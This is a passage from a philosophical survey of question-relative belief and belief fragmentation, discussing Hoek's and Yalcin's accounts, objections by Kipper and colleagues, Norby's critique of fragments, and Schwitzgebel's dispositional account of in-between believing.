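To explain how Mandy makes this connection, Hoek needs a relation between questions. A question R is *part of* a question Q if every cell of R is a union of cells of Q, so that every complete answer to Q settles R. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", and for the card numbered from 1 to 12, "Is it even?" is part of "What is the number?" The questions about Detroit and Michigan are not parts of each other, since neither figure settles the other, but both are parts of the combined question of how many murders there were in each.

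Hoek then places two constraints on belief:

- *Closure under parthood*: suppose that someone believes A relative to Q, that R is part of Q, and that B is an answer to R that follows from A. Then they believe B relative to R.
- *Partial closure under conjunction*: suppose that someone believes A relative to Q and B relative to R, and that R is part of Q. Then they believe the conjunction of A and B relative to Q.

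Closure under parthood means that someone who believes it is 5 July, relative to the question of the date, also believes it is July, relative to the question of the month. Partial closure carries answers in the other direction, from a part to the whole. Yalcin's definition requires neither, because it allows a person's answers to different questions to conflict.

Hoek derives both constraints from his belief-action principle and a further assumption, which he calls the Duck Principle. It holds that someone who behaves as if they had a belief, and does so because of what they believe, really has it. In the date example, any decision whose payoffs depend only on the month also raises the question of the date, because the date settles the month. So in these decisions too, someone who believes that it is 5 July avoids any option that is dominated given that it is 5 July, which includes every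 option dominated given that it is July. Their belief about the date therefore makes them behave as if they believed that it is July, so by the Duck Principle they do believe it.

His argument for partial closure under conjunction uses a bet. Suppose a man believes that Beth's house number is 22, relative to "What is Beth's address?", and that she lives on Broad Street, relative to "What street does Beth live on?" Yet he posts her parcel to 22 High Street. Say that a parcel is worth 10 if it reaches her and 0 if it doesn't. We now offer him a bet that pays 1 if she lives on Broad Street and costs him 20 if she doesn't. Given his belief about the street, he takes it. These are the payoffs of what he has done and of an alternative:

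| | 22 Broad Street | 22 High Street | 22, another street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post to High Street, take the bet | 0 + 1 = 1 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Post to Broad Street, refuse the bet | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The alternative is better in every column, and the columns cover all the worlds where the house number is 22. So he has chosen a dominated combination, contrary to his belief about the address. To avoid this, he has to post the parcel to Broad Street from the start, as he would if he believed the address was 22 Broad Street. Kipper and colleagues note that the argument makes a questionable assumption, since someone who posts the parcel to High Street when that is the only decision might not do so when the bet is also on offer.

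With these constraints, Hoek can describe inference as taking up new questions. Suppose Mandy takes up the combined question about Detroit and Michigan. By partial closure, her view on it includes her belief that Detroit had over 200 murders, which rules out every combination in which Michigan had 200 or fewer. By closure under parthood, she then believes that Michigan had over 200. She gains these beliefs by drawing new distinctions, without new evidence.

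The constraints also prevent some inconsistencies and allow others. Someone's views about the capitals of Europe and of Asia have to agree about Turkey and Russia, because both questions cover those countries. But a person can believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob and that Cob is taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs have one person in common and don't disagree about his height. The conflict appears only when someone considers all three heights together.

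*Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek 2024) applies this picture to a puzzle from psychology. An unmarried man is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George, who is married. In a study by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86% of participants said there wasn't enough information to tell whether an unmarried person is looking at a married one. The answer is yes, because if Kate is married, the man is looking at a married person, and if she isn't, she is an unmarried person looking at George. On Hoek's account, those participants went wrong because they had not divided the possibilities by whether Kate is married. He allows that some may have thought of this question and dismissed it as not worth pursuing, since they had no way to answer it.

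### The card code

According to Kipper and colleagues, Hoek's constraints bring back much of the problem that he set out to solve. They describe Chip, whose debit card has the security code 107. He has memorised the code, and he gives it without hesitation when a bank teller asks for it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Relative to "What is the code?", Chip believes that it is 107.
2. In every possible world where the code is 107, it is prime.
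3. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so "Is the code prime?" is part of that question.

Closure under parthood implies that Chip believes his code is prime, relative to "Is the code prime?" The same reasoning implies that he believes it is the 28th prime and that he knows its other mathematical properties. Yet people can know their card codes without knowing any of this.

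Hoek's account gives the right result if Chip's belief is relative to "Is the code 107?" Answering "no" doesn't settle whether the code is prime, so "Is the code prime?" is not part of that question. But the teller asked what the code was, and Chip had an answer.

William III's belief about war with France and the detective's belief about the butler were easier to explain, because William lacked the concept of nuclear war and the detective had overlooked the chauffeur. But Chip may know what a prime is and already be wondering whether 107 is one. Yalcin's account handles him only a little better. It allows Chip to have no belief relative to "Is the code prime?", but it implies that if he believes the code is 107 relative to "What is the code?", then relative to that same question he also believes the code is prime.

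Hoek could insist that Chip doesn't believe that his code is 107, relative to "What is the code?", until he has worked out these consequences. This would fit with Hoek's 2024 chapter, where he writes that beliefs with many parts are hard to acquire because one has to acquire the parts as well. But Kipper and colleagues object that almost every answer has consequences that are hard to see, so on this view people would have hardly any beliefs relative to questions with many answers. These include questions that Hoek uses as examples, such as what the date is.

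An example from Hoek's chapter also conflicts with his constraint. He argues that Joe can rationally believe that a box contains exactly 13 cartons of a dozen eggs each without believing that it contains 156 eggs, because Joe may not have bothered to multiply. But the number of cartons and the number of eggs in each determine the total, assuming there are no loose eggs. If Joe counted the cartons to find out how many there were, closure under parthood implies that he already believes the total is 156.

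### The phone number again

Kipper and colleagues use partial closure under conjunction to turn the story of Juliet against Hoek:

1. Relative to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?", Juliet believes that it does. This is why she left the house.
2. Relative to "What is Romeo's number?", she believes that it begins with 212-529. This is why she dialled those digits.
3. Romeo's full number settles whether it ends in 6300, so the question in the first premise is part of the question in the second.

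Partial closure then implies that Juliet believes, relative to "What is Romeo's number?", that it is 212-529-6300. She should therefore finish dialling, so the account fails on the example that motivated it.

Going back to Hoek's own description of the questions doesn't help. A list of the people whose numbers end in 6300 settles whether Romeo's does, and so do the last four digits of his number. "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is therefore part of both questions, and Juliet's answers to them have to agree on it.

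Hoek's best response may be to deny the second premise and say that Juliet has a view about the first six digits but none about the last four, not even the trivial view that they are some four digits or other. But in Hoek's 2024 chapter, a person who poses a question acquires a view about it. Juliet is standing in the booth trying to remember the last four digits, so her belief from home would carry over and she would know them. Hoek also can't easily say that the question is too large for her to take up, because it has 10,000 cells and the question about the first six digits, which she can answer, has a million.

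Hoek's chapter defends partial closure by arguing that someone who is unsure whether John's number is 76453 or 86453 must be unsure of its first digit. By the same reasoning, because Juliet is unsure how Romeo's number ends, she must be unsure whether it ends in 6300. But then she would have had no reason to leave the house. The principle is plausible for people who can use everything they know about a number at once, which Juliet can't do.

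### One question in different words

Even without the two constraints, an account that builds questions from possible worlds cannot distinguish questions that divide the worlds in the same way. Suppose Chip looks at a list of all the three-digit primes, without knowing what they have in common, and believes his code is on it. The worlds where his code is one of 101, 103, 107 and so on are exactly the worlds where it is a three-digit prime. "Is the code one of these numbers?" and "Is the code a three-digit prime?" therefore divide the worlds into the same two cells, and on Hoek's definition they are the same question. Switching from one to the other is an *equivalent rewording*, a change of words that leaves the possible answers, and so the question, the same.

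Kipper and colleagues call the resulting principle *closure under equivalence*. If someone believes an answer relative to a question, they also believe any answer true in the same worlds, relative to any question with the same cells. So Chip believes that his code is a three-digit prime, whether or not he realises what the list contains.

Necessary truths make this problem worse. "107 is prime" and "107 either is or isn't prime" are both true in every world, so they express the same proposition, and anyone who believes the second believes the first. "107 isn't prime" is true in no world, so it expresses the same proposition as a contradiction. Hoek's account also rules out belief in contradictions, so it implies that nobody can mistakenly believe that 107 isn't prime.

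Yalcin's account has the same feature, which limits what relativity to questions can explain. An equivalent rewording does not change the question in Yalcin's or Hoek's sense, so if someone answers differently after the rewording, something else must explain the difference.

### A chess position

Yalcin suggested that people miss consequences because finer questions have a higher encoding cost, which is the number of yes–no distinctions needed to separate their possible answers. In an earlier paper, Kipper and colleagues test this suggestion on chess. "Is there a forced checkmate?" has two possible answers, so it takes 1 bit, while "What is the position?" takes about 133 bits. If encoding cost were the obstacle, the question about checkmate would be easier. But a competent player can take in the whole position and still not know whether there is a forced mate.

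The player may even know a method that would give the answer. *Minimax* works through every sequence of moves and replies, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. In many positions this would take far too long. So the player lacks the time to compute the answer, while the number of bits measures only how much information it takes to represent the possible answers.

The chess case was aimed at Yalcin, but it is also a problem for Hoek's account. Given the rules, a position (including whose turn it is) settles whether there is a forced mate, so the question of whether there is a forced mate is part of the question about the position. Closure under parthood then implies that a player who knows the position also knows whether there is a forced mate. Hoek motivates his account with a similar case, a scrambled Rubik's cube, which perplexes people although the information they need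 is in front of them. He might answer that people have views about a few faces of the cube at a time, never the whole arrangement. That answer is harder to defend for a chess player who can set up the whole position from memory.

### Three ways to defend the account

Kipper and colleagues consider three replies on Hoek's behalf, one of which appeals to beliefs about sentences. Perhaps Chip believes that his code is prime but doesn't believe that the sentence "The code is prime" is true, so he can't answer when asked. This is consistent with closure under parthood. Whether the sentence is true depends on what its words mean as well as on the code, so the question of whether it is true is not part of "What is the code?"

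They object that defenders of the classical model could say the same about Hoek's own examples, and would then not need questions. It is also strange to say that someone who understands English believes that the code is prime but not that the sentence is true. And some decisions don't involve sentences. If Chip is considering changing his code to a prime number for security, the payoffs depend on whether his present code is prime, whatever the English word "prime" might have meant.

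Moving to questions about sentences doesn't avoid closure either. "107 is prime" follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers, and whether it is true is part of the question of which sentences of arithmetic are true. So if Chip were a mathematician who hadn't yet worked out that "107 is prime" is true, Hoek would have to say that Chip doubts one of the axioms or rules of inference, even if Chip has them all in front of him and accepts every one.

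Another reply is to add impossible worlds, such as a world where the code is 107 but not prime. Then being 107 no longer guarantees being prime, so "Is the code prime?" is no longer part of "What is the code?" But if we admit every impossible combination, there are also worlds where it is 5 July but not July, and "What month is it?" is no longer part of "What is the date?" The constraints would then apply to almost nothing. The abstract of *question relative knowledge for minimally rational agents* describes an attempt to combine impossible worlds with subject matter in an account of knowledge. To keep Hoek's constraints, any such account needs a principled way to exclude worlds where 5 July isn't in July while keeping worlds where 107 isn't prime.

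Finally, Hoek could drop the constraints. But he derived closure under parthood from his belief-action principle, and without that principle he has no answer to Stalnaker. Partial closure under conjunction might be easier to give up, because its derivation depends on the questionable assumption about bets. That would help with Juliet but not with Chip, and Hoek would lose his explanation of how Mandy connects Detroit with Michigan.

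He might instead change the definition of when a decision raises a question. Suppose that a decision raised only the coarsest question that settles its payoffs. A decision that depended on whether the code is prime would then not raise "What is the code?", and Chip's belief that the code is 107 wouldn't have to guide him. But someone who believed that it was 5 July also wouldn't have to act as if it were July. The definition would need to treat these cases differently, even though 107 is necessarily prime and 5 July is necessarily in July.

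Hoek does not address these objections in his 2024 chapter. The chapter appeared in the same year as *Idle Questions*, but he wrote it in 2019 and made only minor changes afterwards.

### Belief relative to circumstances

Kipper and colleagues think Hoek also ties belief too tightly to action. Juliet might be able to say Romeo's number when asked but not dial it, or she might forget the last digits only when she panics or loud music is playing. Chip might pick out his code from a list that includes "none of the above" but fail to recall it when filling in a blank. In these cases the question, as a set of possible answers, can stay the same while the person's ability to answer it changes.

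Kipper and colleagues propose that belief depends on circumstances, of which the question someone faces is only one. A match is disposed to light when struck, but only under normal conditions, which include the presence of oxygen. Similarly, on their view, a belief is a disposition to act on some information under normal conditions, which may concern the believer's state of mind, their surroundings or how a question is presented to them. Elga and Rayo's access tables also pair information with conditions, but the information in each row is still closed under entailment, whereas Kipper and colleagues want to allow failures of closure even in a mind without fragments.

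In their 2022 paper, Kipper and colleagues turn this idea into a formal definition. It uses the following ingredients, where φ is a sentence such as "the code is 107":

- C(φ, w) is the set of worlds in which conditions are normal for believing φ, from the standpoint of a world w.
- A decision ⟨O, t⟩ consists of a set of options O and the time t that the person has to choose between them.
- α is the person's decision algorithm in a given world, which takes a decision and returns an option. If it doesn't finish within time t, the person does nothing.
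- (φ) is the *actionable content* of φ, the information that someone who believes φ is disposed to act on.

A person believes φ in w if, in every world in C(φ, w) and for every decision they face there, their algorithm does not return an option that is *weakly dominated* given φ. An option is weakly dominated if some other option is at least as good in every world where φ is true and better in at least one. Doing nothing must count as an option. Otherwise someone who always ran out of time would never choose a dominated option, and so would count as believing everything.

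Actionable content is needed because few decisions depend on a single fact. Suppose Chip's code is 107 and the bank teller asks for it. The best reply is usually "107", but not in worlds where the teller is a fraudster, so the code alone doesn't make "107" the right answer. The actionable content adds background information, for example that the teller is honest. For a sentence that is true in no possible world, such as "107 isn't prime", the actionable content might be the information that the sentence is true. That gives people something to act on when they believe an impossibility, but in these cases it brings back beliefs about sentences.

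On this definition, someone who believes φ must also believe ψ if the actionable content of φ includes that of ψ and every circumstance that is normal for ψ is also normal for φ. Closure can fail when the second condition doesn't hold. To believe that his code is one of 101, 103, 107 and so on, Chip needs an algorithm that quickly returns "yes" when someone reads him the list. To believe that it is a three-digit prime, he needs one that quickly returns "yes" when someone asks whether it is a three-digit prime. He can have the first algorithm without the second, even though the two questions are the same in Hoek's sense. The definition also fits the chess player's difficulty, because minimax would eventually find the forced mate, but not before the player has to move.

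Hoek had already raised a worry about accounts of this kind. If Mary thinks that eating beans every day will keep her healthy, we expect her to eat them every day. But if beliefs showed themselves only on special occasions, we should expect her to eat beans only on those occasions. Kipper and colleagues reply that calling vases fragile and sugar soluble lets us explain and predict a great deal, even though these dispositions also depend on normal conditions.

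The comparison with sugar and matches shows that dispositions with conditions can be useful, but in those cases we can find out the conditions independently. Chemistry, for example, explains why a match needs oxygen. In Chip's case, Kipper and colleagues choose the circumstances that intuitively go with each sentence, and their definition doesn't limit which circumstances can count as normal. With enough freedom in that choice, the definition could fit almost any pattern of successes and failures. Kipper and colleagues call their proposal tentative and leave further constraints to later work.

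The algorithms offer a firmer basis for predictions, because we can ask how someone works out an answer. Most people check whether 294 is divisible by 6 partly by checking whether it is divisible by 2. Someone who uses this method and believes that 294 is divisible by 6 will normally also believe that it is divisible by 2. But someone who has memorised the multiples of 6 up to 294 might not believe that it is divisible by 2.

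## Is question-relative belief a rival to fragmentation or a version of it?

An access table pairs information with conditions, and facing a question is one such condition. Yalcin's account therefore looks like a version of fragmentation, and Yalcin called his 2021 chapter *Fragmented but Rational*. Bozdag discusses the chapter in a thesis on belief revision, under the heading "Partition-sensitive fragmentation". According to Bozdag, Yalcin replaces Ramsey's single map with an atlas. Each map is consistent, but different maps may conflict, and several can guide a person at once. Möller Kalpak (2020), in *Delusions and other question-sensitive beliefs*, also describes Yalcin's analysis as both fragmented and relative to questions. Hoek agrees that Yalcin is a fragmentation theorist, but presents his own question-relative account as an alternative to fragmentation.

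### Turning questions into an access table

Yalcin's function B takes a question and returns the cells that the believer has left open. To turn it into an access table, we write one row for each question the believer has taken up. The question is the condition, and the information available is ⋃B(Q), the set of worlds in the open cells. For Jack, who can say where Beatrice Ogden lives but can't name the person in 23-H, this gives:

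| Question Jack faces | Open cells | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Which apartment does Beatrice Ogden live in? | 23-H | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Who lives in 23-H? | One for each name he can't rule out | Nothing relevant |

Without the middle column, this is essentially the table that Elga and Rayo give for Jack.

If every condition in a table is a question, we can also translate in the other direction, from the table to a function B. Where a row pairs a question Q with a set of worlds r, B(Q) is the set of cells of Q that overlap r, {q ∈ Q : q ∩ r ≠ ∅}. This loses information if r includes only some of the worlds in a cell, because B can record only answers to Q.

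Elga and Rayo point out one difference between the two models: Yalcin uses the question to determine which propositions are accessible. In the card example, Ana's row for "Is it even?" would contain the information that the number is even. In an ordinary access table, this also gives her access to the proposition that the number is not 7, but on Yalcin's account that proposition is invisible. We can keep this feature in the translation by checking each proposition against the question in its row. We can also preserve the difference between Frank, who wonders whether it is raining in Topeka, and Rem, who hasn't thought about it, by giving Frank a row for the question with nothing relevant in it and giving Rem no row for it.

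### Conditions that are not questions

Many access tables can't be translated into Yalcin's terms, because their conditions differ in something other than the question. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition, looking at a surface with a diagonal slot. She can neither say what angle the slot is at nor hold a card at the same angle. But when asked to put the card in the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. Each task requires an answer to the same question, what angle the slot is at. An access table can have a row for each task, but Yalcin's function returns only one value for each question.

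Something similar happens in people without brain damage. To turn a bicycle right, a cyclist typically starts by steering left. Competent cyclists do this all the time, but Elga and Rayo say most would report the opposite if asked to explain how to turn. How to steer and which explanation is correct both depend on whether steering left starts a right turn, so these cyclists seem to have two answers to one question. Yalcin could avoid this result by treating the steering as a skill rather than a belief.

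He could also say that a cyclist's beliefs change on getting off the bicycle. Elga and Rayo consider a similar suggestion about Jack, that he has no belief about who lives in 23-H until someone mentions Beatrice Ogden. They ask what in Jack's earlier state of mind lets him acquire the belief so easily. If nothing does, his memories aren't part of his state of mind. If his memories do, we still have to specify which of them he can recall in which conditions, as an access table does.

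Even when Yalcin's function can describe a case, it may group the beliefs differently than fragmentation does. Lewis explained his mistake about Princeton with two fragments. Yalcin's function could instead give him three answers to three questions: that Nassau Street runs east–west, that the railway runs north–south, and that the two are parallel. These descriptions predict different answers if we stop Lewis on Nassau Street and ask which way the railway runs. The fragment that guides him there implies that it runs east–west, like the street. But if his answer depends only on the question, he should say north–south, as he would on the train.

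### Hoek's web of questions

Hoek's 2024 chapter develops an idea from Christopher Cherniak, who wanted a standard of rationality that ordinary people can meet. A *minimally rational* person sees the direct consequences of their beliefs and avoids blatant inconsistencies, but may miss remote consequences and hidden inconsistencies. Hoek remarks that buying a calculator makes sense only for someone who isn't ideally rational. It is hard to say which consequences are direct and which inconsistencies are blatant.

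No inference seems more direct than the one from a conjunction to one of its parts. Someone who thinks that John is nasty, brutish and short thinks that he is short. But if propositions are sets of worlds, the principle that anyone who believes a conjunction believes its parts brings back full closure. If p entails q, then "p" and "p and q" are true in the same worlds, so anyone who believes p also believes "p and q", and therefore q.

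Hoek avoids this by treating what someone believes as a question paired with an answer. Believing "p" can then differ from believing "p and q", because the conjunction may answer a larger question. He notes that Yalcin instead keeps propositions as sets of worlds and gives up the principle about conjunctions. On Yalcin's account, someone can believe "A and B" relative to a combined question without believing A relative to its own question.

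Hoek also thinks fragmentation allows too much inconsistency. If separate fragments don't constrain each other, someone who believes p may also believe not-p in another fragment, so we can't use what people believe to infer what they don't believe. We could require every pair of fragments to be consistent, but Hoek finds this arbitrary. It is unclear why the rule should stop at pairs, or how isolated fragments would stay consistent.

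His own condition, *Harmonic Parts*, combines the two constraints from the previous section. Someone with a view on a question must believe, about each part of the question, exactly what that view implies. He adds that a minimally rational person doesn't believe the trivial contradiction.

Hoek uses the example of Joe to show how much inconsistency this still allows. Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that it is on Wednesday, but he hasn't put these facts together. He finds nothing in his diary for Wednesday evening and concludes that he is free. His three beliefs answer questions with no part in common, and Hoek's condition allows them. If Joe combined the date of the party with each of the other two beliefs, he would believe both that he is free on Wednesday, when the party takes place, and that he has to go to the party on Wednesday. These beliefs give opposite answers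 to the question of whether he has to go to the party that day, so Hoek's condition excludes them.

Most questions overlap with others, which overlap with further questions, so a person's views on unrelated matters can constrain each other indirectly. Hoek calls this structure a web of questions and contrasts it with "isolated compartments". He compares an inconsistent set of beliefs to a Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object in which every small region makes sense and the regions overlap with no sharp boundary between them. He suggests that beliefs may really be fragmented in people with split brains or dissociative personalities, but regards those cases as pathological.

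### How much disagreement each account allows

Yalcin and Hoek therefore differ mainly in how far they require a person's answers to different questions to agree. Yalcin's 2018 version requires only a single state for each question, so someone could believe that it is 5 July, relative to "What is the date?", and that it is August, relative to "What month is it?" On Hoek's account, a minimally rational person's answer about the date fixes their answer about the month. Möller Kalpak argues that Yalcin's model needs further constraints on rationality, because without them it risks counting even delusions as rational, if delusions are beliefs.

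Yalcin's 2021 version is stricter, at least as Bozdag describes it. A person can't have two maps if one draws every distinction that the other does. A map of the date draws every distinction that a map of the month does, so nobody can have both, and the conflict between July and August can't arise. Hoek cites the same chapter but says that Yalcin puts no coherence constraints on answers to different questions. The two descriptions are compatible if Yalcin restricts which maps a person can have but doesn't require overlapping maps to agree.

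The cases of Lucille and Jack illustrate this difference. Lucille recognises Gretl's name but can't recall it. "Was it Gretl?" is part of "What was the youngest von Trapp child's name?", so separate maps for these two questions would break the 2021 rule. Separate maps for Jack's two questions, which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in and who lives in 23-H, wouldn't break it, because neither question is part of the other. But if 23-H has one occupant and nobody has two apartments, then "Does Beatrice Ogden live in 23-H?" is part of both. Jack's view about her apartment implies that the answer is yes, while his view about who lives in 23-H leaves it open. Hoek's condition rules out this combination.

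| Account | Two answers to one question (the cyclists) | A question and its part (Lucille) | Overlapping questions (Jack) | Questions with no common part (Joe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access table | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yalcin, 2018 | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yalcin, 2021, as Bozdag describes it | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hoek, 2024 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

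For Hoek, "excluded" means that the person isn't minimally rational. That seems harsh on Jack, who has only forgotten a name. Hoek could say that Jack has no view about who lives in 23-H, but the objection from Juliet's case applies here too. Hoek expects ordinary people to mostly meet his condition, and people fail to recall names often enough to make that doubtful.

Fragmentation theorists can also accept constraints between fragments. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) develops a decision theory for fragmented minds with a "local coherence assumption", which guarantees that as a person's attention shifts, further batches of obvious logical information become available to them. Hoek's constraints therefore distinguish him from theorists who leave fragments unconstrained, but not from everyone who uses access tables.

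### Do fragments explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation* (2014), Norby argues that fragments, as philosophers usually invoke them, are not psychologically real. His example is Magellan, whose beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street conflict in the same way as Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway. Magellan sometimes gives directions that fit his beliefs about the streets' compass bearings, and sometimes directions that fit his belief that the streets are parallel.

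Norby doubts that psychology will find anything that corresponds to Magellan's fragments. Whether someone can recall a fact depends on how recently and how often they have recalled it before, and on the cues around them. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". Cues can also bring back one memory but not another from the same memory system. Psychologists widely accept that memories about animals depend on a different system from memories about tools, but a picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses and not about spiders. This person might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that any creature with eight legs is an arachnid, without ever noticing the conflict. The boundary between fragments would then fall within a single memory system.

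Norby thinks the fragmentation model is trivial if fragments are only a way of modelling behaviour. The model implies that someone who believes p will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. But a fragment counts as active when the person is disposed to act as if its contents are true, so the model implies only that people who are disposed to act as if p is true are disposed to do so. We could instead specify the conditions in which people recall particular facts, but then we could predict their behaviour from those conditions without using fragments.

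A weaker law, that believers act on p in some circumstances, doesn't distinguish believing p from merely going along with it. Suppose someone says the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. A listener who knows the tooth isn't gold may talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. Murez (2021), in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, describes a similar dilemma, in which fragments may either explain very little or conflict with the evidence.

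Elga and Rayo answer that access tables explain behaviour by identifying patterns in it, and that decision theory is equally neutral about what produces a person's degrees of belief. The best version of this reply is that putting two beliefs in the same fragment makes a prediction that could be false. If Magellan's beliefs about the two compass bearings share a fragment, then whenever one guides him, the other should be available too. Norby's evidence about cues suggests that this prediction will sometimes be false, and a table with a separate row for every cue would explain very little.

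Elga and Rayo can also distinguish belief from going along with something, because they don't think having information available in one condition is enough for belief. Their rule of thumb, adapted from Schwitzgebel, is to ascribe a belief to someone if the access table predicts enough of the dispositions people associate with that belief. The listener who talks as if the tooth were gold, but only during one conversation, doesn't pass this test.

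Bendaña and Mandelbaum can reply that fragments are real stores and that there is experimental evidence for them. They add that anyone who thinks the mind processes stored information has to ask how that storage is organised, whether or not they call the information belief. But Norby's point about cues applies to their evidence too, since a change of room also changes the cues.

Question-relative belief is another way to avoid triviality, because we can often identify the question independently of what the person does. On Hoek's account, we can tell from a decision's payoffs which questions it raises before anyone has acted. The claim that a belief guides the decisions raising its question can therefore be wrong, as it arguably is for Juliet and the phone number. But how recently someone recalled a fact doesn't change the question they face, so questions can't be the only conditions that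 matter.

### Which fragmentation thesis is the rival?

Question-relative belief can accommodate the modelling claim when the relevant conditions differ in which question a person faces. Yalcin's function is then an access table whose conditions are questions, and Hoek's web adds rules about how the rows must fit together. The table also needs conditions other than questions to cover the slot and bicycle cases.

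If question-relative belief is meant as a complete explanation, the storage claim is a rival to it. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view, someone can revise a belief in one store and keep the old version in another, so they may answer the same question differently in different surroundings. The dog that salivates at the bell in one room but not the other seems to be an example, if its expectation of food counts as a belief. But Yalcin's function allows only one answer to whether food will follow the bell. The two accounts are compatible if the question is only one of the things that determine which store a person uses.

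## What is it to be in between believing and not believing?

We can use an access table to describe what information Jack has in each condition without deciding whether, overall, he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. To decide that, Elga and Rayo use their rule of thumb adapted from Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside. Schwitzgebel himself holds that having a belief is nothing more than having enough of the dispositions people associate with it. He describes people as in between when they have too many of these dispositions to lack the belief outright but too few to have it outright.

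### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares beliefs with character traits. Hot-tempered people tend to respond angrily to minor provocations, take a long time to cool off after a fight and quickly feel frustrated when they can't have their way. To be hot-tempered is just to have tendencies like these. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of believing that there is beer in the fridge. If Joe believes this, he has dispositions of three kinds:

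- *Behavioural* dispositions are tendencies to say and do things. Joe looks in the fridge when he wants a beer, offers one to a thirsty guest and says that there is beer in the fridge if someone asks.
- *Phenomenal* dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences. Joe would feel surprised if he opened the fridge and found no beer, and he sometimes says silently to himself that there is some.
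- *Cognitive* dispositions are tendencies to enter mental states that aren't wholly a matter of conscious experience. Joe is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house.

Some dispositions are of more than one kind. If the beer seemed to have run out, Joe would search the fridge anxiously, which involves both behaviour and feeling.

Earlier philosophers often appealed to dispositions to replace talk about minds with talk about behaviour. Roderick Chisholm objected that a belief leads to a particular action only in combination with other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that his aunt's train arrives in 25 minutes will go to the station only if he wants to meet her. Schwitzgebel can accept this because he isn't trying to eliminate talk about minds, so he can mention those desires when he describes a disposition. He can also allow for Galen Strawson's imagined "weather watchers",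 which have beliefs about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them, because they can still feel surprise at a storm and draw conclusions from a clear sky.

The *dispositional profile* of a belief is the cluster of dispositions people tend to associate with it. Nobody could list them all, but we can easily start a list, even for a belief nobody has ever considered, such as that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard. No single disposition is necessary for the belief, just as a tiger need not have four legs, and none is sufficient. Schwitzgebel defines believing something as matching its profile "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". A person matches the profile better the more of its dispositions they have and the more central those dispositions are.

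Whether it is appropriate to say that someone believes something depends on why we want to know. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans, so she won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. If we want to predict her score on a quiz about dates, we may say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, but for other purposes we may not. Schwitzgebel holds that the child's state of mind stays the same and only the best short description of it depends on the describer's interests, whereas on Yalcin's account what someone believes depends on the question they have taken up.

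### Which failures count against a belief

A person can believe something without showing every disposition in the belief's profile on every occasion. Joe might not tell his guest about the beer because he is stingy with it, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances *excusing conditions*, and he doesn't count an excused failure against the belief. Dispositions hold only "all else being equal", much as traffic in Los Angeles slows at five o'clock on weekdays unless there is a holiday or a freak snowstorm.

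Physical incapacity, outside threats and a momentary blackout clearly excuse someone for not acting as a believer would. But if Joe tells a guest he has no beer, and he isn't lying, hasn't misunderstood and is under no threat, we naturally conclude that he doesn't realise there is beer in his fridge. The case is harder if Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a beer. His ignorance excuses some of what he does, but it also leaves him with only some of the dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge.

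Schwitzgebel considers whether a failure to match the profile for a belief is excused when it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances. A Joe who fears the bomb still thinks silently about his beer, and he would behave normally if the bomb were gone. But if he sincerely denies having any beer, he will probably fail to match the profile in other ways too. Schwitzgebel decides that this test adds nothing, because we already allow exceptions to any generalisation that remains broadly accurate. We still have to judge how widely the person would fail to match the profile and how much those failures matter, and he doesn't think explicit rules can replace practised judgment.

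Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, tests the account with a skater who is sure that the ice is dangerously thin. He skates warily and shudders at the thought of falling through, but he doesn't warn anyone or contradict people who say the ice is safe. His dispositions are mixed, but he may just be a nasty prankster who hopes to see someone fall in. As Rowbottom acknowledges, excusing conditions deal with this case, because the skater's wish explains his silence without casting doubt on his belief.

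In *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, Tumulty (2012) distinguishes blocked dispositions from missing ones. Someone who keeps quiet about a friend's surprise party still has the disposition to say what she believes when asked, but something inhibits it. If she lacked the disposition, she would deviate from the belief's dispositional profile in that respect. Sometimes there is no clear answer as to whether a disposition is blocked or missing, and Tumulty also counts people in such cases as in between believing and not believing.

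Like Schwitzgebel, Kipper and colleagues hold that the dispositions involved in belief have conditions. They use normal conditions to define each belief, so someone who acts on the information under those conditions fully has the belief. Schwitzgebel instead uses excusing conditions to set aside some failures to show these dispositions, and the remaining failures can leave a person in between believing and not believing.

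### A surname, a definition and a divine force

Schwitzgebel introduced in-between believing in a 2001 paper with three cases, which Rowbottom summarises and criticises. The first is about Konstantin, who lived across the hall from Schwitzgebel in his first year at university. Schwitzgebel fully believed then that Konstantin had a certain surname. He expects to have forgotten Konstantin altogether by the age of eighty. For much of the time in between, he will remember the surname in some contexts and not in others. If the belief were still there during that time but harder to access, it would at some point have to go from fully present to absent, and Schwitzgebel finds it odd to suppose that this happens at a single moment.

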